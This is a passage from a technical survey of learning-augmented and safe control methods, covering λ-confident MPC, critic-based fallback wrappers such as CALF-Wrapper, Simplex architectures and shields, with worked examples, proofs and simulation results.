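The matrix that multiplies the state does not contain λ, so λ can change, even abruptly, without destabilising the loop, as long as the forecasts are bounded and do not depend on the state. Such forecasts act like one more bounded disturbance. In the running example, if the forecasts have size at most v, the state stays within about 1.68w + 1.88λv of the target in the long run, where w is now the size of the largest true disturbance.

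The forecasts still affect the cost. Suppose a constant disturbance of 1 pushes the running example, and each forecast is constant too. The long-run cost per step is then:

| Forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 4.63 | 1.88 | 0.96 |
| −1 (wrong sign) | 4.63 | 9.21 | 15.6 |

For a fixed λ, Li and colleagues bound the competitive ratio by

1 + 2‖BH⁻¹Bᵀ‖ · min{ λ²E/OPT + (1 − λ)²/c, 1/c + λ²W/OPT }.

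Here E is the accumulated forecast error, W is the same sum computed from the forecasts, OPT is the best cost in hindsight and c depends on the system. When the forecasts are good, the first option in the braces is smaller for λ near 1. The second does not contain the error, so it holds for any forecasts. But it can be large if the forecasts predict strong disturbances and the actual disturbances are weak, because OPT is then small.

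They also describe a simpler rule, which follows the forecasts until their total error passes a threshold and ignores them afterwards. With a tiny threshold, this rule is formally optimal when the forecasts are perfect and nearly optimal in the worst case. But it then discards a forecaster after its first small mistake, so it is of little use in practice. They therefore bound the ratio for every level of error and tune λ with the least-squares fit described earlier.

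The tuned version's ratio is at most

1 + 2‖BH⁻¹Bᵀ‖ · E/(OPT + cE) + O(V²/OPT),

where V measures how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time. The first part levels off as E grows. The last part is small for smooth sequences, but for a disturbance that alternates between 1 and −1, V grows in proportion to the length of the run, T, and so does the bound.

In simulations of a robot following a curve and of a charging station with batteries, the tuned rule came close to the best fixed λ at each error level. It also performed well on a nonlinear cart-pole under a constant outside force, where the theorem does not apply.

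### One plan from mixed parameters

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the idea to constrained nonlinear systems. The dynamics, costs and constraints may all depend on an unknown parameter φ(t), such as a disturbance, a friction coefficient or a price. At each step the controller receives k learned predictions of φ and k nominal values from the rough model. It computes λ times each learned prediction plus 1 − λ times the corresponding nominal value, then solves a single MPC problem with the results, so it never averages two actions.

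This is the 2021 method when φ is an added disturbance, the nominal values are zero, and the system is linear and unconstrained. Mixing predictions of other parameters can change the feedback. Suppose the learned prediction for the coefficient in the running example is 0 instead of the true 1.2. With λ = 1, a long-horizon MPC applies no control, because in its model the deviation vanishes on its own. With a nominal value of 1.2, the mixed coefficient is 1.2(1 − λ), and the true closed loop is stable only for λ below about 0.68.

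Li acknowledges that a fixed λ may fail to stabilise the system, and lets the controller learn λ while it runs. Write e for the error of a learned prediction and ē for that of the corresponding nominal value. The loss assigned to the plan made at time t is

ξₜ(λ) = ( Σ ρ(i)·‖λe(t+i) + (1 − λ)ē(t+i)‖ )², summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

The weight ρ(i) limits how strongly a prediction i steps ahead affects the current action. In the running example, an error of 1 in the disturbance forecast for the current step changes the action by 0.66, while the same error in the forecast for five steps ahead changes it by 0.007.

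The controller cannot evaluate this loss until all k true parameters are known, so it updates λ with a delay:

λ(t) = λ(t−k) − β·∇ξₜ₋ₖ(λ(t−k)), clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

∇ξ is the slope of the loss and β is a step size. Each value builds on the one from k steps earlier, so the rule is equivalent to running k separate learners, each updated once every k steps.

Suppose that k = 1, β = 0.05 and ρ(0) = 1 in the running example, with a nominal forecast of 0 and a true disturbance of 1. Each correct forecast then closes 10% of λ's distance to 1. λ falls from 1 to 0 in seven updates if the forecast is −1, and in one update if it is −4. Unlike the wrapper for black-box actions, the rule lets λ recover when the forecasts improve. But with k = 5, each learner acts only every fifth step, so the same seven updates take 35 steps.

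### What feasibility requires

Theorem 1 of *Learning-Augmented Control* guarantees recursive feasibility for any sequence of λ. It assumes that the set Φ of possible parameters is convex and that, from every state in the set X of allowed states, some allowed action keeps the next state in X. It also assumes that if an action does this for one parameter in Φ, it does so for all of them.

Because Φ is convex, it contains the mixed parameter, so MPC can find an action that keeps the predicted next state in X. By the second property, the true next state is also in X, so the same argument applies at the next step.

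The second property is very restrictive. Let X in the running example be the states between −1 and 1, and let the disturbance lie between −0.1 and 0.1. An action that would bring the state exactly to 1 without a disturbance is acceptable for φ = 0 but leads to 1.1, outside X, for φ = 0.1. The same problem arises for almost any bounded X with an added disturbance, however small. A controller that steers towards the centre may never choose such an action, but the theorem no longer covers that controller.

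Designers of robust MPC usually tighten the constraints instead. Here the mixed forecast and the true disturbance differ by at most 0.2, so requiring the predicted next state to lie between −0.8 and 0.8 keeps the true state between −1 and 1. This works if the actuator can apply actions of up to 0.5.

### The cost bound

The cost theorem also requires the optimal plan to vary smoothly with the predictions. Li assumes that the cost has positive curvature in every direction the constraints leave open, that the constraints active at the optimum are independent of one another, and that the second derivatives are bounded. Together, these assumptions imply that the influence ρ(i) of predictions decays exponentially with distance.

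These conditions must hold for every state in X and every parameter in Φ, but they can fail at the edge of a safe set. If actions in the running example are limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, the only action at x = 1 that keeps the state in X is −0.2. Both the action and the next state are then at their limits, and two active limits cannot be independent when there is only one free variable.

The proof uses a method from *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022). The method compares each action with the best one available from the same state, bounds the gap by the prediction errors, and uses the fading influence to show that the gaps do not accumulate. That paper's results allow errors of any size when the predictions are of disturbances in a linear system, but require sufficiently small errors for constrained nonlinear systems. Li's theorem does not limit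 the size of the errors because it assumes the regularity conditions hold throughout Φ.

The resulting competitive ratio is at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ, with

ζ = ((3G² + 2)ℓ/OPT) · [ γ²ρ(k)²T + E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂) + 4G²γ²√(Tk + k²) ].

G bounds the sum of the weights ρ(i), ℓ bounds the curvature of the cost, and γ is the diameter of Φ. The three parts in the square brackets have different origins:

- γ²ρ(k)²T is the price of ignoring everything beyond the planning horizon. It shrinks quickly as k grows.
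- E₁ and E₂ are the accumulated, weighted errors of the learned and nominal predictions. Their combination is zero if either source is perfect and never exceeds the smaller error.
- The square root is the price of learning λ during the run.

The middle part can be too small by a factor of up to two. If both sources make the same error, no mixture can reduce it, but the formula gives half that error. Replacing the middle part with the smaller of E₁ and E₂ repairs the proof.

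The bound approaches 1 for perfect forecasts if OPT grows in proportion to T and k grows with the logarithm of T, but it is too loose to be informative at practical run lengths. In the running example with k = 5, T = 200 and a constant disturbance of 1, which Φ allows to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the learning part alone makes the bound about 185, whereas a controller that followed forecasts of −1 throughout would have a ratio of about 16. The run would have to last about five million steps for the learning part of ζ to fall to 1.

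For linear systems with added disturbances, Li removes the variation V from the earlier bound and gives a lower bound of the same form. The lower bound is stated for any policy, but its proof considers only controllers that keep λ fixed, so the proof does not cover controllers that adjust λ, including Li's own.

All of these results also assume that the true parameters become known after each step. An added disturbance meets this condition if the user knows A and B, but other parameters may not. For example, if x = 1 and u = −0.8 lead to a next state of 0.4, the system could be 1.2x + u or 1.6x + 1.5u, and the user cannot tell which from one observation.

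### Why a cost bound is not a stability proof

*Learning-Augmented Control* proves feasibility and bounds the total cost over a finite run, but it does not construct a Lyapunov function or prove that the state converges. For example, if the cost of each step is x², a total cost of at most 10T would allow x to reach nearly 45 in a run of T = 200 steps. Feasibility keeps the state inside X, but the state could keep moving within X and never converge.

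The cost bound is weakest for a single deviation with no further disturbances, which is the case stability theory starts from. In that case, OPT stays fixed as the run gets longer, but the learning term grows with √T, so the bound grows without limit.

In some settings, a bound on regret does imply stability. In *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) consider linear feedback whose gains may change over time but do not depend on past states. Under further technical conditions, they prove that such a loop is asymptotically stable if its regret grows at most linearly with T. The cost must penalise every deviation, with a weight that does not fade over time. In their counterexample, which discounts future costs, an unstable loop still has linear regret. The result does not cover Li's controller because its λ depends on past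 observations.

*On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (2023) analyses a predictive controller that recomputes a regret-optimal plan at each step for a constrained linear system. The paper proves both a regret bound under disturbances and local exponential stability without them.

### Three simulated tests

Li tests the method over 200 steps with k = 5 and β = 0.05. In the first two tests, a robot moving in a plane follows an unknown looping curve. The baselines are MPC that relies fully on the forecasts, LQR, and the 2021 self-tuning rule. The first test adds random errors to the forecasts, with total sizes from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1, and averages five runs at each level. The cost of the MPC baseline rises steeply with the error, while the new method's cost stays close to that of MPC at low error and close to that of LQR at high error.

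In the second test, the forecasts are perfect for the first and last thirds of the run. During the middle third, an error of size 4 corrupts them at two of every five steps. λ drops to nearly zero when these errors begin, and the new method has the lowest total cost, 22.9 in normalised units. Li describes the trusting MPC as unstable, but if its actions were not limited, its closed-loop matrix would be the same as LQR's, and bounded forecast errors would raise the cost without making the state diverge.

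The attack is easier to learn than one that repeated every seven steps would be, because its five-step period matches the number of learners. Under the rule as printed, two of the five learners receive only corrupted forecasts during the attack, and the other three receive only clean ones.

The third test uses a one-dimensional nonlinear robot arm,

x(t+1) = x + 0.5 sin x + 0.2u·e^(−|x|) + φ,

with the same kind of attack and a constraint that x stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The baselines are MPC with the learned forecasts, MPC with forecasts of zero, and the self-tuning rule on a linearised model. Li reports smaller cost spikes and a steadier λ for the new method.

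This system does not meet the feasibility theorem's second property. If the error of size 4 is spread evenly over five forecasts, each forecast is off by about 1.8. The plan puts the next state between −0.2 and 0.2, but the true state differs from the planned one by about 1.8λ. Unless λ is already below about 0.22 when the attack starts, the first corrupted forecast pushes the arm outside its limits before the delayed rule can react.

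All three tests use forecasts of added disturbances, so they don't cover the more general case in which the learned component predicts the dynamics, costs or constraints.

### Turning a policy into a predictor

Some black-box policies already consist of a predictor and a planner. For example, a building controller might forecast the weather and then run MPC. If the vendor exposes the forecasts, the user can take them and discard the planner.

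A policy that returns only actions is harder to convert into a disturbance forecast. In a linear system whose inputs have independent effects, the user can always find a forecast that would make MPC choose the policy's action. If the gap between the policy's action and LQR's is bounded, this forecast is also bounded, and the state stays bounded for any λ. If the gap grows with the state, the forecast does too, and λ again becomes part of the feedback loop.

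In the running example, the controller u = 0.5x is equivalent to a one-step forecast of −1.96x. With this forecast, the λ-confident action is −0.79x + 1.29λx, which is the λ-weighted average of the two controllers' actions.

The learning rule eventually detects the problem. With no true disturbance, k = 1, β = 0.05, ρ(0) = 1 and λ starting at 1, a state that starts at x = 1 rises to 2.05 before λ reaches 0 and LQR brings it back. But the rule reacts to the square of the forecast error, which is tiny near the target, so λ falls slowly there. From x = 0.001, the state grows by about 70% per step for the first ten steps, with λ still at 0.99, and peaks at about 1.5. It then converges, but the total cost is more than three million times the best possible. This loop is not asymptotically stable, because a small initial deviation does not stay small.

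With constraints or nonlinear dynamics, an equivalent prediction may not exist. MPC never plans to violate its constraints, so no prediction can make it reproduce a policy that violates them. Li lists learning from an external policy's actions as future work.

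## Switching to a fallback when the learned value estimate stops rising

Averaging two controllers, or switching between them repeatedly, can make a system diverge even if each would stabilise it alone. A wrapper that switches only finitely many times avoids this, because the last controller to act determines where the state ends up. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, by Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, presents such a wrapper, called CALF-Wrapper (CALF stands for "critic as Lyapunov function"). At each step, it applies either the black-box action or the model-based advice, using the policy's own critic to help choose between them.

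A critic v̂(x) estimates the total reward that the learned policy will collect from state x onwards, often discounting later rewards. If the reward is the negative of a cost, v̂ is negative and approaches zero near the target. Then −v̂ resembles a Lyapunov function, and a rising v̂ suggests progress towards the target. But v̂ is only an estimate, and it describes the system the policy trained on.

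Suppose again that the running example's black-box policy, u = 0.5x, comes from the simulator with the opposite sign convention. Its total cost there is 2.45x², so a perfectly trained critic is v̂(x) = −2.45x². On the real system the policy diverges, so the critic's values are badly wrong, although they still rank states correctly by distance from the target.

### The acceptance rule

The wrapper stores a reference value, which starts at the critic's value for the initial state. The user chooses a threshold ν above zero, an initial trust p between 0 and 1, and a fading factor q below 1. At each step t, the wrapper does the following:

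1. If the state is in the goal set, or in a larger region that the user has reserved for the fallback, apply the fallback's action.
2. Otherwise evaluate the critic. If its value exceeds the reference by at least ν, apply the black-box action and raise the reference to the new value.
3. If it does not, apply the black-box action anyway with probability p·qᵗ, and leave the reference unchanged.
4. In all remaining cases, apply the fallback's action.

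In the running example with an exact model, ν = 0.2, p = 0 and an initial state of 1, the reference is −2.45. LQR acts first because the critic has not risen yet. The state falls to 0.41, where the critic's value is −0.40, so the wrapper accepts a black-box action, which pushes the state up to 0.69. LQR then brings the state down to 0.28 and the critic reaches −0.19, just enough for a second acceptance, which raises the state to 0.48. After that, LQR acts alone, because another acceptance would require a critic value above zero. The total cost is 3.16, compared with 1.95 for LQR alone.

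The LQR fallback produced every rise in the value estimate in this run. The switching rule checks only whether the state has improved, not which controller improved it, so progress under LQR returns control to the black-box policy.

The rule helps when the black-box policy is good, but how much it helps depends heavily on which controller chooses the first action. Suppose the true residual is 0.3x, the black-box policy is optimal for that system, and the critic is accurate. With p = 0, LQR chooses the first action and the wrapper's cost is 2.95, about halfway between LQR's 3.25 and the optimal 2.63. Almost all of the excess over the optimum comes from that first action. Setting p = 1 gives the first action to the black-box policy and lowers the cost to 2.63, even if q = 0.

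### Why the fallback eventually acts alone

The main theorem concerns a goal-reaching property: from every starting state, the distance to the goal set tends to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. If the fallback has this property and the critic has a finite upper bound, the wrapped policy has the property too, with the same δ. The proof has four steps:

1. Each acceptance by the critic raises the reference by at least ν, and the reference can never exceed the critic's upper bound. If it starts at −200, the bound is 0 and ν = 1, there can be at most 200 such acceptances.
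2. The expected number of random acceptances is at most p + pq + pq² + …, which equals p/(1 − q). A count with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1.
3. So with probability 1 there is a last black-box action. Nobody can recognise it while the system is running, so the proof fixes a time k instead and imagines the fallback acting alone from then on. By assumption, this imagined run fails with probability at most δ.
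4. If the wrapper really does use only the fallback from time k, the real run and the imagined one coincide. The probability that this happens and the run fails is therefore at most δ. As k grows, the probability that the black-box policy has finished acting approaches 1, so the overall probability of failure is also at most δ.

The proof needs no minimum time between switches, because only the stretch after the last switch matters.

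Its premise about the fallback is stronger than δ suggests, because the chance of success must be at least 1 − δ from every state, including those that a failing run passes through. By Lévy's zero-one law, a memoryless fallback that meets this premise for any δ below 1 reaches the goal with probability 1. A robot that tips over in 1% of runs and cannot get up violates the premise, since its chance of success from the fallen state is zero.

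The rewards determine the cap at which to clip the critic's value estimates. If rewards are never positive, no true value can exceed zero, so the cap is zero. If the largest possible reward r is positive and the discount factor g is below 1, the cap is r/(1 − g).

As with a decreasing λ, the learned policy has a finite period of use, but the theorem limits only the number of critic acceptances, not their timing. The reference never falls. In the run above it ends at −0.19, so if a gust later throws the state back to 1, LQR has to handle the whole recovery. Shen and colleagues' objection to a decreasing λ therefore applies here too.

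### What a poor critic can do before the state converges

The proof does not require the critic to be accurate. However, if the critic is constant, its value estimate never rises, so the black-box policy acts only when a random draw allows it. The wrapper then behaves much like the fallback and loses most of the benefit of the learned policy.

A misleading critic can do more harm. Suppose the critic's value starts at −200 and rises by 1 each time the state grows by 70%, until it reaches 0. With ν = 1 and p = 1, the black-box policy u = 0.5x supplies the first action and, because the critic's value keeps rising, the next 200. The state reaches about 10⁴⁶ times its starting value before LQR brings it back. This critic is contrived, but it satisfies the theorem's only condition on critics.

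The random draws can cause trouble even with a sensible critic. With p = 1 and q = 0.99, which the paper uses for episodes of 1,000 steps, the acceptance probability takes about 46 steps to fall to 63%. In the running example, the state tends to grow until then, and in a typical run it peaks at around 100,000 times its starting value. The theorem still holds if actions have no limit. If actions are limited to between −1 and 1, LQR cannot recover from that far away, so the theorem's premise about every starting state fails and the system may never return.

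### Bounds on distance and settling time

Two further theorems limit these excursions for all starts within a chosen distance of the goal set. They assume that one step can move the state only a limited distance, and they add three premises:

- The random draw is switched off in every state that the critic rates below the starting state.
- The critic is continuous, and the states it rates at least as highly as the worst permitted start form a bounded set.
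- The fallback converges at a known rate. From a distance d, its distance after t steps is at most β(d, t), a function that falls to zero over time and is the same for all starts.

The first two premises confine the learned policy to a bounded region. The state can leave that region by at most one step before the fallback takes over, and β limits the distance after that. If the bound β holds with probability 1, so does the resulting limit on the distance.

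In the running example, with actions between −1 and 1 and a start within 1 of the target, the critic −2.45x² allows black-box actions only when the state is between −1 and 1. One action can take the state from there to at most 2.2, and LQR always moves it inwards from that distance, so the state never exceeds 2.2 whatever the black-box policy does. For u = 0.5x the limit is 1.7, compared with a peak of around 100,000 when the draws are on everywhere. The critic gives wrong values for this system but ranks its states correctly, so the improvement comes entirely from the ranking.

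A counting argument bounds the settling time. If the learned policy acts at most m times, its actions split the fallback's actions into at most m + 1 stretches, so at least one stretch within the first (m + 1)·n steps contains n fallback actions in a row. In the example with ν = 0.2 and p = 0, m is at most 12, and LQR needs n = 5 steps to get from 2.2 to within 0.1 of the target. The state therefore arrives within 65 steps, though it took only six in the run described earlier. With p = 1 and q = 0.95, the bound for arriving with 99% probability rises to 815 steps. To keep the state close after it arrives, the user must let only the fallback act in the region around the target.

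If β bounds only the average distance, the guarantees are weaker. The expected distance stays below a constant Δ at all times, and the probability of exceeding a distance R during T steps is at most (T + 1)Δ/R. This bound is useless for long runs because it exceeds 1 once T + 1 exceeds R/Δ. Settling also requires the sum of β(d, t) over all t to be finite when the system starts at the edge of the reserved region.

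The first version of *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, from May 2025, assumed that the fallback keeps to its bound with probability 1 − δ and concluded that the wrapped policy does too. That doesn't follow, because each return to the fallback is another chance to fail. With a 1% risk each time and 50 independent returns, the total risk is about 39%. The 2026 version corrects this by assuming a bound that holds either with probability 1 or on average, and in the second case it counts the returns.

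Neural critics may not satisfy the second premise, because they can give high values to distant states that never appeared in training. Malaniya and colleagues show how to lower the critic outside a ball that contains the training data, without retraining. The user also has to choose deliberately to satisfy the first premise. By default, their software keeps the random draw on in every state outside the reserved region, so the stronger bounds apply to the default setup only if p = 0.

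### Four simulated tasks

The experiments use two familiar control problems and two navigation tasks. A motor must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, and a cart must do the same with a pole. An underwater vehicle must reach an opening at the surface, preferably without crossing a contaminated zone. A robot moving at constant speed must reach a goal, and earns a bonus of 50 if it first intercepts a drifting treasure. The fallbacks are simple controllers that do not account for the zone or the treasure. The learned policies come from two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO on the first two tasks and TD3 on the other two.

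TD3's critics estimate the value of state-action pairs, so the wrapper evaluates two critics at the policy's action and takes the lower value. The whole computation takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor.

For each task, Malaniya and colleagues saved a poor, a middling and a good policy from the training run, each with the critic at that point. They tested six settings of p and q, with 100 trials per combination. The "conservative" setting has no random acceptances. The "guarded" setting uses p = 1 and a value of q at which random acceptances alone would give the learned policy 10% of the steps. The most permissive setting raises this share to 95%.

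They also trained PPO and TD3 with an added penalty for missing the goal, adjusting its weight during training to aim for a failure rate of at most 5%. These are the Lagrangian baselines, named after the multiplier that sets the weight. The table gives the average return and the share of trials that reached the goal for the good policies on three of the tasks:

| Controller | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Underwater vehicle |
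|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 (100%) | −763 (100%) | −660 (100%) |
| Learned policy alone | −341 (77%) | −625 (92%) | −539 (100%) |
| Lagrangian baseline | −274 (100%) | −557 (100%) | −577 (100%) |
| CALF-Wrapper, Guarded | −203 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

Guarded has the best average in every column, and it beats both of its component controllers by a statistically significant margin on the pendulum and the underwater vehicle. The learned policy probably contributes most early, when there is more to gain, while the fallback reliably completes the task. The fallback supplied about 84% of the actions in these three tasks.

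The treasure task shows most clearly why reaching the goal reliably matters. With the good policy, Guarded always reached the goal and earned 33.3 on average, while the fallback earned −30.1. With a setting meant to give the learned policy at least 70% of the steps, the average was slightly higher, at 34.0, but only 6% of trials reached the goal. Apparently the policy had learned to collect the treasure and then stay near the goal without entering it.

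The Conservative and Guarded settings reached the goal in every trial, even with the poor policies. But 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and the trials varied only the starting conditions, with one set of policies per task. More permissive settings often ran out of time. With the poor pendulum policy, 72% of trials reached the goal at a target share of 50%, and 2% did at 95%. These timeouts don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't limit how long reaching the goal can take.

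The theorem also explains little of the success within an episode. The pendulum experiments used ν = 0.0155, so a critic whose value starts at −100 could in principle accept about 6,450 actions, far more than the 200 steps in an episode. The fallback stayed in control because the critic's value seldom exceeded its previous best.

A poor policy can make the return much worse even when the wrapper still reaches the goal. With the poor underwater policy, Guarded had an average return of −1,889, nearly three times as negative as the fallback's. Across all tasks and settings, the wrapper's return with poor policies was significantly lower than the fallback's in 15 of 24 comparisons and higher in only one. With good policies, it was significantly higher in 23 of 24.

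The Lagrangian baselines' results depended more on the stage of training. The baselines reached the goal in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of trials on the four tasks early in training, and in at least 99% on each task late in training. Guarded earned more reward than the baselines on every task early and late in training, but less on the two navigation tasks halfway through. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the wrapper starts with a working controller, whereas the baselines must learn to reach the goal.

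To test the effect of critic errors, the researchers added random noise to the critic's output in the Conservative setting. The goal-reaching rate stayed at 100% even when the noise had a standard deviation of 200ν, though at that level the underwater vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the fallback's −660. This is expected, because one large positive noise value raises the reference so far that later values seldom exceed it. Since random noise pushes the wrapper towards the fallback, this is a milder test than a critic that consistently overrates bad states, which could push the wrapper away from it.

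None of the reported comparisons tests the critic against a simple timer that switches to the fallback after a set number of steps. On the pendulum with the good policy, Conservative improved the return from −373 to −215 by letting the learned policy supply 12% of the actions, which shows that the critic's choices are useful. It is unclear how much of this gain would have come from using the same number of learned actions at the start of the episode.

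### The original CALF learns while it operates

CALF-Wrapper grew out of a learning algorithm. *A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2022) already suggested calling on a stabilising policy whenever a critic update fails. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, built the full method around this idea. Their critic Q estimates future cost, so progress means a falling value. At each step the algorithm proposes the action with the lowest estimated cost, then searches for new critic weights that fit the recorded data and satisfy two constraints:

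- The critic's value for the current state and action is at least ν lower than at the last successful update.
- The value lies between c₁‖x‖² and c₂‖x‖², for constants c₁ and c₂ that the user chooses.

If such weights exist, the algorithm adopts them and applies its own action. Otherwise it keeps the old weights and applies the fallback's action. The estimated cost can't fall below zero, so there can be at most as many successful updates as the initial value of Q divided by ν, and eventually the fallback acts alone, as in the wrapper.

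The second constraint ties CALF's critic to the distance from the target, so the algorithm can accept its own action only in states within √(c₂/c₁) times the initial distance, or about 3.2 times when c₂ = 10c₁. The wrapper's basic theorem does not provide this protection. However, CALF has to solve a constrained optimisation at every step and keeps changing its policy, so it cannot be used with a frozen black-box policy. The wrapper can, because it only evaluates existing networks.

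Osinenko and colleagues tested CALF on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target past a high-cost spot. CALF reached the target in all 25 random seeds and learned to steer around the spot, which the fallback drove straight through. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, never succeeded, and a modified version without the fallback succeeded in only some runs. MPC with a 15-step horizon had the lowest cost, but it needs a model.

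In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to systems with random transitions and ran the method on a physical TurtleBot3 robot. They report a lower total cost than PPO and the modified SARSA when only a few training episodes were available. CALF-Wrapper has so far run only in simulation, and it does not detect or prevent constraint violations on the way to the goal.

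## Backup controllers and shields: replacing unsafe actions

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* points out that while critic-based switching aims to reach a goal, Simplex architectures and shields aim to prevent constraint violations. They apply the black-box action unless it could lead to a violation, and otherwise substitute a safe one, usually from a fallback controller, called the backup in this literature.

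Suppose the running example limits actions to between −1 and 1 and requires the state to stay between −6 and 6. The backup is the clipped LQR controller, which recovers only from states between −5 and 5. From 5.5, even the strongest correction at every step leads to 5.60, 5.72, 5.86 and then 6.04. States between 5 and 6 therefore satisfy the constraint, but no allowed sequence of actions can prevent a later violation.

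### The Simplex architecture

Crenshaw (2008) traces the Simplex architecture to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers first used the architecture to upgrade control software safely while a system was running. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having an unverified advanced controller that normally runs the system, a simple verified controller that stands by, and a rule that switches to the simple controller when the system is about to leave the recoverable set.

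*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set as the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves under backup control. A rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can stops within a distance of v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. A state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. In the running example, the recoverable set is |x| < 5.

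The switch has to come before the state leaves this set. At x = 4.5, a single action of 1 takes the state to 6.4. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) likewise notes that in a swing-up task, one wrong input can carry the state outside both the estimated recoverable set and the true one.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to look one step ahead. The simplest is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one step, and to use the backup everywhere outside the smaller set. In the running example, no action can move the state from below 3.33 to 5, so this rule would use the backup from 3.33 outwards, whatever the policy proposed. The other two ways are to simulate the proposed action or, if the system is uncertain, to compute every state the action could lead to. Both allow a policy that pushes inwards to keep control all the way to 5.

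Finding the recoverable set is usually the hard part. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses functions similar to Lyapunov functions that prove safety instead of convergence. Such proofs often cover only part of the true set, which leads to unnecessary switches. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore enlarge the proven set during operation. Suppose the initial proof for the running example covers only |x| ≤ 3. At x = 2.5 the policy proposes an action that would lead to 4.0, so the backup takes over. The software then finds that from 4.0 the backup would have followed the path 3.80, 3.56, 3.27, 2.93. Because this path returns to the proven set, the software adds those states to it. The next time the policy proposes such an action, the switching rule accepts it.

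### Checking the backup's future at run time

Mehmood and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, drop the requirement that anyone verify the backup in advance. In their Black-Box Simplex architecture, both controllers are black boxes, and the backup supplies a whole sequence of future commands. Each step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action, and the backup proposes a sequence to follow it.
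2. A decision module simulates the action and then the sequence. If the path stays safe and ends where the system can safely remain, the module applies the action and stores the sequence.
3. If the check fails, the module applies the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

If the wrapper starts with a checked sequence, it always has one stored, so safety follows by induction. A faulty backup can make the wrapper more restrictive but cannot make it unsafe. Mehmood and colleagues used model predictive control as the backup for a group of robots, and neural networks as the backup for groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, which the run-time check caught.

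In the running example, suppose each sequence has five commands and must end within 1 of the target. The check accepts the black-box policy's first two actions, which take the state from 1 to 1.7 and then to 2.89. The third action would take the state to 4.47, and five commands could not bring it from there to within 1 of the target. The module therefore applies the stored command −1 instead, and the state falls to 2.47.

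Stored commands do not respond to what happens after the check. If the state is off by 0.1 when the module begins a sequence, the error grows to 0.62 after ten commands. For systems with disturbances, Mehmood and colleagues therefore check the whole set of states that the system could reach under the commands.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding, which simulates a feedback backup instead of a fixed list of commands. The backup first uses a recovery policy, which may be a neural network, to try to steer the system into an invariant set around a resting point, and then uses an LQR controller to keep it there. The shield accepts an action if the backup would safely bring the system from the resulting state into the invariant set within N steps.

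With |x| ≤ 1 as the invariant set in the running example, the horizon determines how much freedom the black-box policy has:

| Backup steps allowed | States from which recovery succeeds | Policy u = 0.5x accepted up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 4.35 | 2.79 |
| 20 | 4.90 | 3.25 |
| No limit | just below 5 | just below 3.33 |

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart-pole that had to move right without the pole tilting more than 0.15 radians. The policy had trained on 200-step runs. In 1,000-step runs without the shield, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. With a horizon of zero, the cart barely moved because it could not leave the invariant set.

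### Solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) do all the planning before the system runs. The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. This language can express both fixed limits and rules that depend on earlier events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The designer also supplies an abstraction, a finite model of every way the environment might respond to each action.

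An algorithm combines the abstraction and the requirement into a game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the abstraction allows, and the controller loses if it breaks the requirement. The algorithm removes every state in which every action could lead to a loss, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The remaining states are the winning region.

In the running example, we can divide the states into cells of width 0.5 and allow the actions −1, 0 and 1. We first remove the cell from 5.5 to 6, because even the action −1 may take the state past 6. We then remove the cell from 5 to 5.5, because it can lead into the removed cell. The cell from 4.5 to 5 remains, so the winning region is |x| < 5, which is also the backup's recoverable set. Cells of width 2 would give only |x| < 4.

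Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is at most 1 litre per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could fill it.

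A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions, but a frozen policy that returns a single action cannot use the list. A post-posed shield checks the policy's action and replaces it only if it is unsafe, so it suits a black-box policy. The replacement can be any safe action, including one that moves the state outwards. At x = 4 in the running example, a shield could replace the action 1 with 0.1 and send the state to 4.9, whereas LQR would move it inwards.

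Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, in that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. They also discuss when a shielded learner still converges, but this refers to the policy converging during training, not to the system's state converging.

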